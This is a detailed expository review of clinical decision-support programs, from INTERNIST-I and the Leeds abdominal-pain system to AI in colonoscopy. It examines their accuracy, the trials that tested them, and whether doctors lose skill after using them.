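Miller and colleagues looked at 42 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969, and kept the 19 in which every major diagnosis was already in the program's database. They argued that a missing disease would make the test unfair. That is reasonable for a test of the program's reasoning, but a doctor can't choose his cases this way. The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses, which pathologists had confirmed or everyone agreed on. They compared the program with the clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital who had looked after the patients, and with the experts who discussed the cases for the journal.

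| | INTERNIST-I | Hospital clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnoses of diseases the patient didn't have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program missed three more diagnoses than the hospital clinicians and ten more than the discussants, but made slightly fewer false diagnoses than either. The clinicians, the discussant or both had also missed 11 of the 18 diagnoses it missed, and it was right in seven instances where one or other of them had failed. Miller and colleagues thought it had performed "remarkably well" for such simple methods, but concluded that it was not reliable enough to use on patients.

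INTERNIST-I's most common fault, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong disease. In one case, it attributed a patient's low blood potassium to a brain disturbance caused by liver failure, because low potassium was in that disease's profile. But low potassium helps to bring on the disturbance and does not result from it. The program then treated the finding as explained and never looked for its real cause. This kind of error is hard to notice because a doctor reading the conclusion would have found a plausible disease with a matching symptom.

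INTERNIST-I didn't use Bayes' rule, but like Warner's program it could count overlapping findings twice. Miller and colleagues give the example of bilirubin, a yellow pigment that usually appears in the urine when the blood level of one form of it is high.

### Three Scottish hospitals

Until the late 1980s, most published comparisons favoured the computer or put it level with doctors. Wardle and Wardle (1978) reviewed the field in *Computer Aided Diagnosis* and reported a typical improvement in accuracy of about 10 per cent. They expected Bayesian programs to do best.

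Graham Sutton (1989) reported the opposite in his *Lancet* paper *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* He tested a program for acute abdominal pain on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals, chosen to represent a range of practice. That was nearly 23 times as many cases as in the first Leeds comparison and almost 200 times as many as the 36 in Warner's test. The program was right in 48 to 59 per cent of cases and an amended version in 56 to 62 per cent, while the clinicians were right in 65 per cent. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing this kind of pain.

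The clinicians scored about 15 points lower than the senior clinicians in Leeds, so part of the change may have come from harder cases, or from diagnoses made at an earlier stage or by less experienced doctors. But even the original program's best result was 33 points below its Leeds equivalent, so difficulty alone does not explain the change well.

Differences between hospitals probably account for much of the rest. Hasman notes that each hospital's referral policy affects how common the diseases are among its patients, and that doctors in different places understood the same terms differently. He warns that this can make the program dangerous. Sutton's figures fit this account. The clinicians' accuracy was constant while the original program's ranged over 11 points, as expected if doctors adjusted to their surroundings and the stored frequencies did not. The figures don't prove it, since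 poorer recording at one hospital may also have lowered the program's accuracy.

Patients can differ even within one hospital. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977) used a Bayesian program in the accident department of the same Leeds infirmary, where 1,537 people arrived with apparent acute abdominal pain over 13 months. They had to exclude 341 (22 per cent) because the pain had lasted more than a week, was incidental to some other condition, or had gone. On the ward, other doctors had already done much of this sorting. A program that works well after a surgeon has decided which patients it suits still depends on that decision, and a busy junior doctor may get it wrong.

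Hasman reports that attempts to extend the Leeds program to gynaecological disorders and indigestion failed because performance fell as the scope widened. Developers had to choose between a short list of diseases, which left out some patients' conditions, and a longer one, on which the program did worse.

Who ran the tests may also have mattered. De Dombal's team was assessing its own program with doctors who knew its forms and definitions. In a review earlier the same year, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), Sutton accused the field of poor trial design, bias and selective reporting. The April 1972 comparison avoided some of these faults. The team tried to include every eligible patient, made the diagnoses before the answer was known, and counted its ten awkward cases as failures. But even a well-run trial can't show that its result will hold elsewhere, and Sutton's study is stronger evidence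 on that question.

His accuracy figures did not fully support his conclusion. A program that is right less often than a doctor could still help the doctor if it is right about patients the doctor gets wrong. Suppose that of 100 patients, a doctor diagnoses 65 correctly and a program 59. The program adds nothing if its 59 are all among the doctor's 65, but it could be valuable if 20 of them are among the 35 the doctor gets wrong. INTERNIST-I scored lower overall, but it was right in some cases that skilled physicians had failed to diagnose.

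A program helps only if the doctor consults it about the right patients and believes it when it is right. Hasman describes a study of trainee doctors in an emergency department who used a computer for advice on fractures. Before consulting it, they were more than 90 per cent confident of their diagnosis and treatment plan, but their diagnoses were correct in fewer than 60 per cent of cases. Doctors this confident have little reason to ask for help, and if they get it, they may dismiss correct answers along with wrong ones.

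### The doctor's findings and the final answer

No program examined a patient in any of these comparisons. The Leeds figure of 91.8 per cent reflects the work of a registrar and a program together, because the registrar had to elicit and record the tenderness before the program could use it. "The computer beat the surgeons" is therefore a misleading summary, since the program was better than the surgeon only at combining his findings. A less skilled examiner would have supplied worse findings, as Warner's colleagues had already discovered with a trainee's checklists. The result supports the hope of fewer mistakes in combining evidence, but it gives no reason to think that a hospital could do without people who can examine an abdomen.

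Programs that read images directly have removed part of this dependence. *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled eight studies that tested AI and clinicians on the same patients. The AI detected 88 per cent of the cancers and correctly ruled out cancer in 88 per cent of the patients with pancreatitis, compared with 77 and 80 per cent for the clinicians. But the AI's lead is less certain than the one in Leeds, because the studies used different kinds of scan and clinicians of varying experience, and lacked formal tests that paired the AI's and the clinicians' diagnoses for each patient. Several reports found AI and radiologists about equal.

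All such scores also depend on whether the recorded final diagnosis is right. If it is wrong for five patients in 100, a program that diagnoses everyone correctly will score 95 per cent, and a doctor who makes the same five mistakes as the record will score 100. The record was probably reliable for Leeds patients whose surgeons had removed an inflamed appendix. It was less reliable for the more than a third of patients whose pain settled without an operation and without anyone finding a cause. Some of them may have had mild appendicitis that got better by itself. The team would have recorded non-specific pain and marked a program wrong for diagnosing appendicitis. Since the surgeons chose whom to operate on, their opinions helped determine which patients got a definite diagnosis.

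## Trials on hospital wards: whether fewer mistakes were made

Burst appendices and needless operations are harder to dispute than a recorded diagnosis, and they are also the mistakes that harm patients. To learn whether a computer prevented them, researchers had to show doctors its advice during treatment, which the Leeds team had not done in April 1972.

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported a much larger trial, with eight British hospitals, more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. De Dombal was a co-author, and his group at the University of Leeds analysed the data.

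### Eight hospitals before and after the computer

The hospitals ran the Leeds program on small desktop machines, mostly the Commodore PET and the Apple IIe. The first hospital doctor to see a patient was a junior, a house surgeon or a senior house officer, one grade above. He wrote the findings on a standard form, and he or a research assistant typed them into the computer. The program used Bayes' rule to compare them with records of 6,000 earlier patients from 13 countries.

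The researchers studied 4,075 patients from a baseline period before the machines arrived and 12,662 from the test period. In half of the hospitals, the baseline lasted about a year and the test period two years.

They devised two measures of serious mistakes. In a bad diagnostic error, the first doctor diagnosed a condition that needs no surgery, or made no diagnosis, and the patient turned out to need an emergency operation. In a bad management error, the hospital delayed a necessary operation by 24 hours or otherwise put the patient's life at risk.

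| | Baseline | Test period |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Surgical team's diagnosis correct after tests and consultation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Bad diagnostic errors | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Bad management errors | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Inflamed appendices that had perforated before surgery | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

Negative laparotomies fell by almost half, from 313 a year to 174, and perforations also fell. Usually one rises when the other falls, because operating at the first suspicion means fewer appendices burst but more healthy abdomens are opened, and waiting has the opposite effect. The surgeons had therefore not simply become quicker or slower to operate.

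A rise in the number of mildly inflamed appendices removed, which would enlarge the appendicitis group without preventing any perforations, probably explains little of the fall in the perforation rate. In the published figures, appendicitis accounted for about 12 per cent of all patients in the baseline period and 13 per cent in the test period, while perforations fell from about 2.8 to about 1.5 per 100 patients.

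The fall in deaths is much weaker evidence. The paper's summary reports a fall of 22 per cent, but if nothing had really changed, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in three.

The rise in first doctors' accuracy also needs some discounting, because the researchers counted a missing diagnosis as a wrong one. The first doctor gave no diagnosis in 14 per cent of baseline cases but only 2 per cent of test cases. When the first doctor did give a diagnosis, accuracy rose from a little over half to about two-thirds, which is a real improvement. A paper form with a space for the diagnosis could have produced the rest of the gain.

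Accuracy is a poor guide to safety when most patients have nothing seriously wrong. At Whipps Cross Hospital in London, which supplied almost a third of the patients, 1,085 of the 1,611 baseline patients had non-specific abdominal pain. A doctor who wrote that diagnosis for everyone would have been right 67 per cent of the time and missed every case of appendicitis. The fall in bad diagnostic errors is better evidence, because giving everyone the same diagnosis would have increased them.

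The program itself was right in 68 per cent of the 5,739 cases in which a doctor used it and the researchers knew the final diagnosis. Adding the cases that doctors had thought too obvious to enter raised this to just over 70 per cent. Because the program was wrong in roughly three cases in ten, a junior doctor had many chances to make a mistake by following it. Adams and colleagues reported that later review corrected a wrong first diagnosis 27 per cent of the time at baseline and 37 per cent in the test period, but they did not report how often a doctor abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing the computer's.

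The team wrote that it would be a major disadvantage if doctors were to "fall under the spell" of the computer and lose their own ability to make decisions. They thought this had not happened, but they based this on how doctors appeared to use the system, since they had not tested the same doctors without it.

### What else changed between the two periods

A before-and-after study can't separate the computer's effect from that of anything else that changed at about the same time. Junior doctors in British hospitals changed posts frequently, so many of those in the test period would have been new. A hospital might also have appointed a better registrar, or family doctors might have begun to send patients in earlier. Adams and colleagues checked that the patients' ages, sexes, diagnoses and arrival rate were similar in both periods. That makes a change in the patients less likely, but it doesn't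 rule out changes in the staff.

People may also work better when they know someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect). The team acknowledged this and argued that a staggered design in four of the hospitals had corrected for it. This argument is strongest for comparisons among groups of doctors in those hospitals, since they were all taking part in the study.

The team rejected the usual remedy of assigning patients at random, saying that it would have been hard to organise and that the system was meant to educate the doctor. The second objection is sound, because doctors can't use the form for one patient and then forget what it taught them when they see the next. But researchers could have randomised doctors or whole hospitals instead.

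In *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (2006), a review for the National Health Service, Liu, Wyatt and colleagues called the uncontrolled before-and-after study probably the weakest design an evaluator can use. They also thought Adams and colleagues should not have pooled results from the hospitals, which had followed different protocols and had in effect run eight separate studies. One of these, in Brighton, had no baseline.

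Pooling the admissions figures can mislead. In three hospitals the computer stood in the accident and emergency department, where doctors decided whom to admit. Admissions fell from 79 to 55 per cent of patients at Leeds General Infirmary, from 67 to 54 per cent at St James's in Leeds, and from 43 to 37 per cent at Whipps Cross. The pooled rate fell from 56 to 47 per cent, but this understates the fall because Whipps Cross, which had the lowest rate, supplied 56 per cent of the baseline patients and only 39 per cent of the test patients. With the baseline mix, the pooled rate in the test period would have been about 45 per cent, a fall of 11 points instead of eight.

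Pooling made the improvement look smaller than it was, though it could exaggerate improvement on another measure. Accuracy trended in the same direction in all seven hospitals that had a baseline, so the criticism affects the size of the gain more than its existence, and it leaves open what caused the gain.

### Forms, feedback and advice

Besides the computer, the doctors had a form listing what to ask, and assistants in several hospitals followed up their cases. Some doctors also received reports on how well they were doing. To separate the effects of these measures, the team divided 112 doctors at four of the hospitals into four groups. The first used only the forms, the second used the forms and the computer, the third used the forms and received feedback on its performance, and the fourth had all three.

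The first doctor's accuracy was 45.7 per cent at baseline, 56.7 per cent with forms alone, and 64.8 per cent with forms and a computer. On these figures, forms added 11 percentage points and the computer another eight. The team's statistical analysis found that forms and computers made significant contributions of about equal size. With forms, computer and feedback together, every hospital averaged at least 68 per cent.

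Two specialists in medical computing, Friedman and Wyatt, later divided the credit very differently. According to Liu and colleagues, whose review Wyatt helped to write, they took the 27 per cent improvement that doctors had reached after six months and attributed 14 per cent to the forms, 13 per cent to feedback, and only 1 per cent to the computer's advice. (The parts come to slightly more than the whole, presumably through rounding.)

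Both analyses could be right. If doctors without the computer improved more slowly but kept improving, they might have caught up by the sixth month, while an average over the whole period still favoured the computer. The computer would then have helped doctors learn faster without making them better in the end. This is only a possible explanation. Doctors in different groups may also have picked up one another's habits, which would make every ingredient look weaker.

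A form can prevent mistakes without calculating anything. It can remind a tired doctor to ask where the pain began, much as McDonald's prompts reminded doctors to order a test. Doctors who use the form record the answers in the same terms, so the surgeon who reviews the case has better information. The form also makes it hard for the doctor to avoid committing to a diagnosis.

According to Sutton's 1989 review, the program lacked "common sense" and was less accurate than clinicians, yet hospitals that introduced it treated their patients better. If the advice was worse than the doctors' own judgment, he reasoned, the benefit must have come from other changes introduced with the program. He attributed much of it to structured data collection and some to feedback, and he urged researchers to work on these instead of the computer.

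His argument is persuasive, but in both it and his conclusion from the Scottish figures he overlooks the help that a less accurate program can give. A junior doctor may benefit from advice that a senior one doesn't need. In the 1986 trial the program's accuracy was 68 per cent, much better than the 46 per cent that first doctors had managed before it arrived. Sutton's clinicians in Scotland had less to gain because their own accuracy was 65 per cent.

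Adams and colleagues, who supported the program, had themselves said it would be "facile" to give the machine all the credit. They thought the whole package had created a climate in which inexperienced doctors wanted to do the work correctly. They said the computer was no substitute for a consultant's opinion, but believed it added something. Two years after Sutton's review, the Leeds group published more evidence that it did.

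De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991), in *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care*, compared three kinds of help for inexperienced doctors in a study of 12,506 patients at Whipps Cross and at Airedale General Hospital in Yorkshire. The doctors had structured forms alone, forms with the computer's advice on each patient, or forms with a computer teaching package. All three improved diagnosis and decisions. Forms with advice did better than forms alone, which was the supporters' answer to Sutton. Forms with the teaching package did at least as well as forms with advice.

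The result for the teaching package matters for the argument about skill because doctors who learn from a computer beforehand can use what they learned at the bedside, without having to judge there whether the machine is wrong about a patient. De Dombal and colleagues thought the finding might be highly relevant to people who were apprehensive about using diagnostic computers in real time. It also suggests that the computer's advice had worked partly by teaching, although the advice and the teaching package could have produced equal results for different reasons.

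However, the study compared groups of doctors over specified periods, so differences between the groups or the periods may explain some of the result. The Leeds group was also testing its own system again. Liu and colleagues analysed studies of the accuracy of such tools and found that the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines success in detecting a disease with success in ruling it out, was three times as high when developers tested their own tools as when independent evaluators did the testing.

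### A closer look at one hospital

*How does computer-aided diagnosis improve the management of acute abdominal pain?* (Wellwood, Johannessen and Spiegelhalter, 1992) looked again at where the benefit came from, using data on 5,193 patients from a single hospital. It shared some authors with the 1986 study. Wellwood was a surgeon at Whipps Cross and Spiegelhalter a statistician in Cambridge. Liu and colleagues describe the study as a trial that randomised 40 doctors to four groups. They examined 15 studies closely for evidence of effects on patients and accepted only this one. They also recalculated its results, as follows.

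| Help given to doctors | Patients | Admitted to hospital | Appendicitis cases the doctor first identified | Perforations, share of all patients | Negative laparotomies, share of all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,610 | 42.8% | 28.4% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Forms | 1,598 | 38.2% | 42.4% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Forms and computer | 986 | 38.5% | 47.9% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Forms, computer and monthly feedback meetings | 999 | 34.2% | 45.6% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

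The admission rate was lower when doctors used structured forms, and adding the computer made it no lower. With feedback meetings, it was about four points lower still. Wellwood and colleagues concluded that the main benefit was that senior house officers diagnosed non-specific pain early and accurately, and they recommended that the whole NHS seriously consider structured forms. Two researchers from the 1986 study had thus moved some way towards Sutton's position.

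The study was too small to show whether the computer prevented the more serious mistakes. Perforations and negative laparotomies were less common in all three groups that had help, but the whole study included only 46 perforations and 78 negative laparotomies, and differences of this size could easily arise by chance. Doctors in every group initially missed more than half of the appendicitis cases, so a first diagnosis of something else did not make it safe to send a patient home.

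The description of the study as randomised also needs qualifying, because its numbers match those for Whipps Cross in the 1986 paper. Adams and colleagues listed 1,611 baseline patients there, with 689 admissions, and 3,583 test patients, with 1,332 admissions. In the 1992 study, the group without help has 1,610 patients and 689 admissions, and the other three groups total 3,583 patients and 1,332 admissions. These are almost certainly the same patients, and the doctors without help were those who worked at the hospital before the computer arrived.

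If so, random assignment may have determined which kind of help a doctor received in the test period, but it can't have determined whether he received any. Comparing the first row of the table with the others is therefore another before-and-after comparison. The comparisons among the three groups that had help are more trustworthy, and they show lower admissions with feedback meetings and no clear effect of the computer. The 1992 study reanalyses part of the 1986 results, so it can't independently confirm them.

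Even the comparison between forms and forms with a computer is a weak test of the program's advice. Senior house officers who had the computer used it in only half of eligible cases, and the output was available before they made a diagnosis in only 39 per cent. If advice seen in time raised diagnostic accuracy by ten points, the group as a whole would improve by about four points, which a study of this size could miss. A hospital manager deciding whether to buy the system would want that smaller figure because it reflects how doctors behave in practice, but it doesn't show how much the advice helps a doctor who reads it.

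### Whether the gains lasted

A trial of a year or two may test doctors while they are still enthusiastic. McAdam, Brock and colleagues (1990), in *Twelve years' experience of computer-aided diagnosis in a district general hospital*, described 5,512 cases of acute abdominal pain at one hospital over a much longer period. They had monitored unaided doctors in 1973. From 1974 to 1976, when junior staff used a small desktop system, their diagnostic accuracy was between 10 and 15 per cent higher. Three years is long enough for several sets of junior doctors to come and go, so the gain probably didn't depend on one keen group.

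The comparison with 1973 becomes less useful in the later years of the record, because tests, treatments and training may have changed. Continued good results in a hospital that still has the computer also cannot show whether its doctors have learned anything lasting. *Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues, 1975), an earlier Leeds study, found that clinicians' accuracy fell back towards its old level when the computer's feedback stopped.

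Many hospitals stopped using the system before the question could arise. Liu and colleagues cite a report from one hospital in the 1986 study, where doctors' use of the computer fell from 64 per cent of cases to 10 per cent. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, studied seven health districts in north-west England that had introduced the system on trial in 1987. After 12 months, only two still used it routinely.

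Time was one obstacle. Liu and colleagues report that doctors at Whipps Cross needed about five minutes to use the computer and about three to fill in the form, and that they skipped the computer when they were overworked or the case seemed easy. In the 1986 trial, almost a third of the doctors who answered a questionnaire afterwards complained that the system took too long when they were busy, although 94 per cent wanted it to be more widely available. Of the cases in which doctors were supposed to seek the computer's advice, they ran the program themselves in only 44 per cent, and a research assistant ran it in another 30 per cent. A hospital that bought the machine without paying for an assistant would therefore have lacked part of what the trial tested.

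Liu and colleagues estimated that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than the computer, but that ratio is far too high. They started from the finding at Whipps Cross that forms alone did about as well, and compared the price of a handheld computer, £70 to £450, with that of one sheet of paper, under 50 pence. But a hospital can use the same computer for thousands of patients, while each patient needs a new sheet. At 50 pence a sheet, forms for 1,000 patients would cost £500, more than the computer. Paper alone would still be cheaper, because real forms would cost much less than that and the Leeds system needed a form as well as the machine. There are stronger reasons to use paper: it saves the doctor time, and there is no good evidence that adding the computer's advice prevented further perforations or needless operations.

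## What happened to doctors' performance when the machine was taken away

When hospitals stopped using the Leeds program, their doctors went back to diagnosing abdominal pain unaided. If using the program had weakened their skills, they should then have done worse than before it was introduced. The Leeds group twice recorded what happened after the computer's help stopped, and McDonald's trial of reminders included a similar test.

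### Two reversals in Leeds

In *Human and Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* (1974), de Dombal and his colleagues reported on 552 patients. The program was right in 91.5 per cent of cases and the clinicians in 81.2 per cent, much as in the 1972 comparison. The share of appendicitis patients whose appendix perforated before the operation fell from 36 to 4 per cent during the trial, then rose back towards its old level after the trial closed.

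The direction of these changes is more believable than their size. In the 1972 comparison the unit had 85 patients with appendicitis in eleven months, or about 23 every three months. Among 23 patients, 36 per cent is about eight perforations and 4 per cent is one, so a few patients who waited too long at home could change the rate a great deal. Later work found no effect as large. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic clinical prediction rules* puts the perforation rate with a diagnostic aid at 0.47 times the rate without one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.19 to 1.15. A fall from 36 to 4 per cent is a ratio of 0.11, which is below that interval. The 0.47 ratio exactly matches the Whipps Cross figures for forms and computer, so it probably comes from the same patients.

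The following year Wilson and colleagues tested a simplified version of the system with staff who had not used the earlier one. The staff needed two months to learn it, after which the system was more accurate than the unaided clinician. Over the first five months of use, the clinicians' accuracy without the computer's answer rose from 73 to 84 per cent. When the computer's feedback stopped, their accuracy reverted "towards" the earlier level, so they may have kept part of the gain.

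### Three things that can happen after withdrawal

When the doctors lost the machine, they got worse only compared with their best months, so these reversals are not clear evidence of deskilling. The table shows invented results for a doctor who sees 100 patients in each period.

| Pattern | Correct before the machine | Correct while using it | Correct after it has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting learning | 70 | 85 | 82 |
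| Return to the old level | 70 | 85 | 70 |
| Fall below the old level | 70 | 85 | 60 |

In the first row, the doctor has learned something from using the machine and kept it. In the second, he made 15 more correct diagnoses while he had the machine and lost that gain when it was taken away, but he can still do everything he could do at the start. Only in the third row has he lost a skill he had before he used the machine. The Leeds results look like the second row, perhaps with a little of the lasting learning in the first.

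A comparison group can change how these results are interpreted. Suppose colleagues who never had the machine improved from 70 to 78 over the same period through ordinary practice. A doctor who went from 70 to 85 and back to 70 would then be eight points behind them, and using the machine might have deprived him of the experience that improved their diagnoses. But if those colleagues dropped from 70 to 60 because the later patients were harder to diagnose, a fall to 60 among the users would not be evidence of deskilling. Neither Leeds study is known to have had such a group, so an apparent return to the original level could hide a small loss of skill.

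Staff changes make the Leeds figures even harder to interpret. Junior doctors moved on every few months, and some of those who worked after the feedback stopped may never have received it. If so, performance returned to its old level because untrained doctors had replaced trained ones, rather than because doctors had forgotten what they had learned.

The second pattern supports one early worry, that doctors would come to depend on the machine. A hospital that counted on 85 correct diagnoses and so employed fewer senior surgeons would be in trouble when the computer broke down, even if no individual doctor had become less able. A test of accuracy also can't measure the loss of standing that practising physicians worried about.

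Feedback and advice may also have different lasting effects. A doctor who is told after each case whether he was right can use that to improve his own judgment, while one who has to fill in a form to get the computer's advice gets into the habit of asking certain questions. He can easily drop that habit on a busy night once nobody asks for the form. Doctors who had learned from the computer teaching package of 1991 would have been less affected when the machine was taken away.

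### Reminders that left no trace

McDonald's trial of 1976 was better designed to detect a lasting effect. According to Tang's *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*, McDonald based his 390 protocols on the medical literature, and the reminders appeared on a printed "Surveillance Report" and on the form the doctor used for the visit. The trial used a crossover design, in which one group of residents (doctors in specialist training) worked with the reminders for about two months while another worked without them, and then the groups switched.

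Residents acted on 51 per cent of 327 events when they had reminders and on 22 per cent of 385 when they did not. The crossover design also made it possible to test for a lasting effect, because half of the residents worked without reminders after using them and the other half before. The first group would have acted on more of the unprompted events than the second if the reminders had taught them lasting habits, and on fewer if the reminders had made them careless. McDonald found that the order made no significant difference.

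This is the second pattern again, now with a comparison group, but the trial could have missed a small effect. If the 385 unprompted events were split evenly between the two orders, each half had about 190, and chance alone could produce a difference of about eight percentage points in either direction, or more if some residents were consistently more forgetful than others. A large carry-over, good or bad, is therefore unlikely. Two months may also be too short for anyone to lose a skill.

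McDonald thought the missed events came from overload, and he also observed that primary-care doctors' time was "saturated". A resident with a full waiting room may know that a certain drug can damage the liver and calls for a test, but he can't keep every such rule in mind while he reads a thick record and talks to the patient. This would explain why the benefit vanished with the reminders, which had drawn doctors' attention to rules they already knew. Tang describes the problem as one of "human frailty, not ignorance or greed", and suggests that doctors accepted the reminders easily because they already intended to do what the reminders suggested.

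Two findings support him. First-year and third-year residents did not differ significantly, though doctors with two more years of training should have missed fewer events if the trouble was ignorance. In a later experiment, *Physician response to computer reminders*, McDonald, Wilson and McCabe (1980) added references to the medical literature to some of the reminders and kept reprints of the articles close at hand. The references did not significantly change how often doctors responded, and did not prompt them to read the articles.

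But a doctor who doesn't know a rule can obey a reminder without learning it, and will then miss the next case once the reminders stop. Doctors who didn't know the rules and didn't learn them from the reminders would therefore produce the same figures. The doctors did not read the articles, perhaps because they were overloaded, so the experiment can't show that they had nothing to learn from them. Even with reminders, residents did not act on almost half of the events, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Some of them may have disagreed with the protocol or had a good reason to make an exception.

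If McDonald was mostly right, his trial is a poor guide to deskilling in other work. Nobody is good at holding hundreds of rules in mind, so doctors have little skill to lose when a machine takes over that job. Finding a small growth on the bowel wall is different, because doctors learn it through long practice and some are much better at it than others.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel, looking mainly for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with fewer later cancers. AI systems now analyze the video during the examination and mark suspected growths on the screen.

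Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. After that, the system switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors had AI on some days and not on others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to let the doctors get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

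| | Examinations | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points in unaided detection had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in 184 of the 648 later patients instead of 145. The odds of finding one were still 31 per cent lower after the researchers allowed for the patients' age and sex. Detection fell at all four centres.

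The figures fit the third pattern, a fall below the starting level. An accompanying comment in the journal called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" (quoted in Healthcare in Europe, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues claimed only that exposure to AI "might" reduce detection.

Other results from the same patients are less alarming. When doctors found any adenomas, they found as many as before, about 1.9 per patient. The number of advanced adenomas per examination was almost the same in the two periods, at 0.062 and 0.063, and doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. Advanced adenomas and cancers are rarer than adenomas in general, so the study could not have detected a small change in them, but it gives no sign that doctors had begun to miss the most dangerous growths.

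### Were the later patients different?

The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. One large change came when Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres could then take more people from their waiting lists, and diagnostic examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. People who had been waiting may have been less likely to have an adenoma. The later patients were also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas are much more common after 60.

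Budzyń and colleagues answered that the later group contained more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas, and that their statistical model adjusted for age and sex. But the model divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over, and it couldn't adjust for anything the centres had not recorded. The Stanford gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thought that unmeasured differences between the groups probably remained. She also found it unclear whether the later patients had been assigned at random to examinations with or without AI.

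Her most damaging objection is that the doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they hurried, not because they had lost skill. Doctors search for adenomas mostly while withdrawing the instrument, and those who withdraw it quickly find fewer. The number of examinations had risen by almost three-quarters, and the researchers had no record of withdrawal times.

The results with AI make it more plausible that the patients or the pace of work changed. Detection with AI in the later months was 25.3 per cent, below the same doctors' rate without it in the autumn. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had less time, detection would fall both with and without AI, as it did. A real loss of skill could also produce this result if the system made up for only half of it.

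In many randomised trials, doctors find more adenomas with AI than without it. Budzyń and colleagues concluded that such trials exaggerate the benefit if the doctors working without AI have already become worse through using it. In Poland, detection in the later months was about three percentage points higher with AI than without it, but still three points lower than before anyone had the system. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which the detection rates were 44.7 per cent with AI and 36.7 per cent without. She considers it hard to apply the argument to those trials without knowing whether the unaided doctors in each one had used AI before.

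The centres that had done best at first also declined most. One fell by 12.1 percentage points from 39.7 per cent, while the two that had started at about 22 per cent changed less. The researchers acknowledged that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That can explain why the better centres fell further than the others, but it doesn't easily explain why all four fell.

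### Skill, attention and habit

The decline was also oddly fast. Budzyń and colleagues argued that time alone was unlikely to have changed the results, because such experienced doctors would not change much in a few months. The same reasoning makes it hard to believe that a few months of occasional AI use could wipe out skills that had taken decades to acquire.

The researchers suggested that people who get used to a machine's help become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. This explanation doesn't require a loss of skill. It would be a change in attention, which might recover after a few weeks of unaided work, whereas a lost skill would need practice to restore. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while examining the bowel with AI, but Zhou points out that it did not examine how long-term AI use affects doctors'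 performance. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations in a longer study by switching the AI off for good and measuring how quickly detection recovers.

In a letter to the journal under the study's own title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) preferred to call the effect "skill reallocation". They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They did not think this harmful in itself, provided that hospitals preserved the abilities people need when the machine is absent or misleading. Reallocation reasonably describes what happened with calculators, but none of the published measures improved for the Polish doctors, and some result should have if they had moved their attention to something more useful. Better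 exposure of the bowel, for example, ought to have helped them find adenomas with or without AI.

In the same exchange of letters, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov pointed out that the detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also lead to cancer. Budzyń and two of his co-authors agreed that any deskilling might be greater for these, since finding them takes more mental effort. They said their study was designed to generate hypotheses and that rigorous trials were the next step. The original paper had suggested randomised crossover trials, the kind McDonald used to test reminders in 1976.

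### Three years without a decline

A longer study, published by Okumura and colleagues in *Endoscopy* in 2025, found nearly the opposite. The accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes how the researchers followed doctors at one centre for three years and analysed more than 4,700 colonoscopies, matched so that the patients were comparable. Detection without AI did not deteriorate after the system came into use. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients at the start improved, and kept the improvement in examinations without AI. Those who had started below 25 per cent neither improved significantly nor declined.

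The better doctors fit the first pattern, lasting learning. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain their result, since it would have pulled the high rates down and the low ones up. But three years of practice might have improved these doctors anyway, the result comes from a single centre, and the team included people who had developed the AI system. Still, a slow loss of skill is much easier to detect over three years than over three months, and the study weakens the case that AI inevitably causes such a loss.

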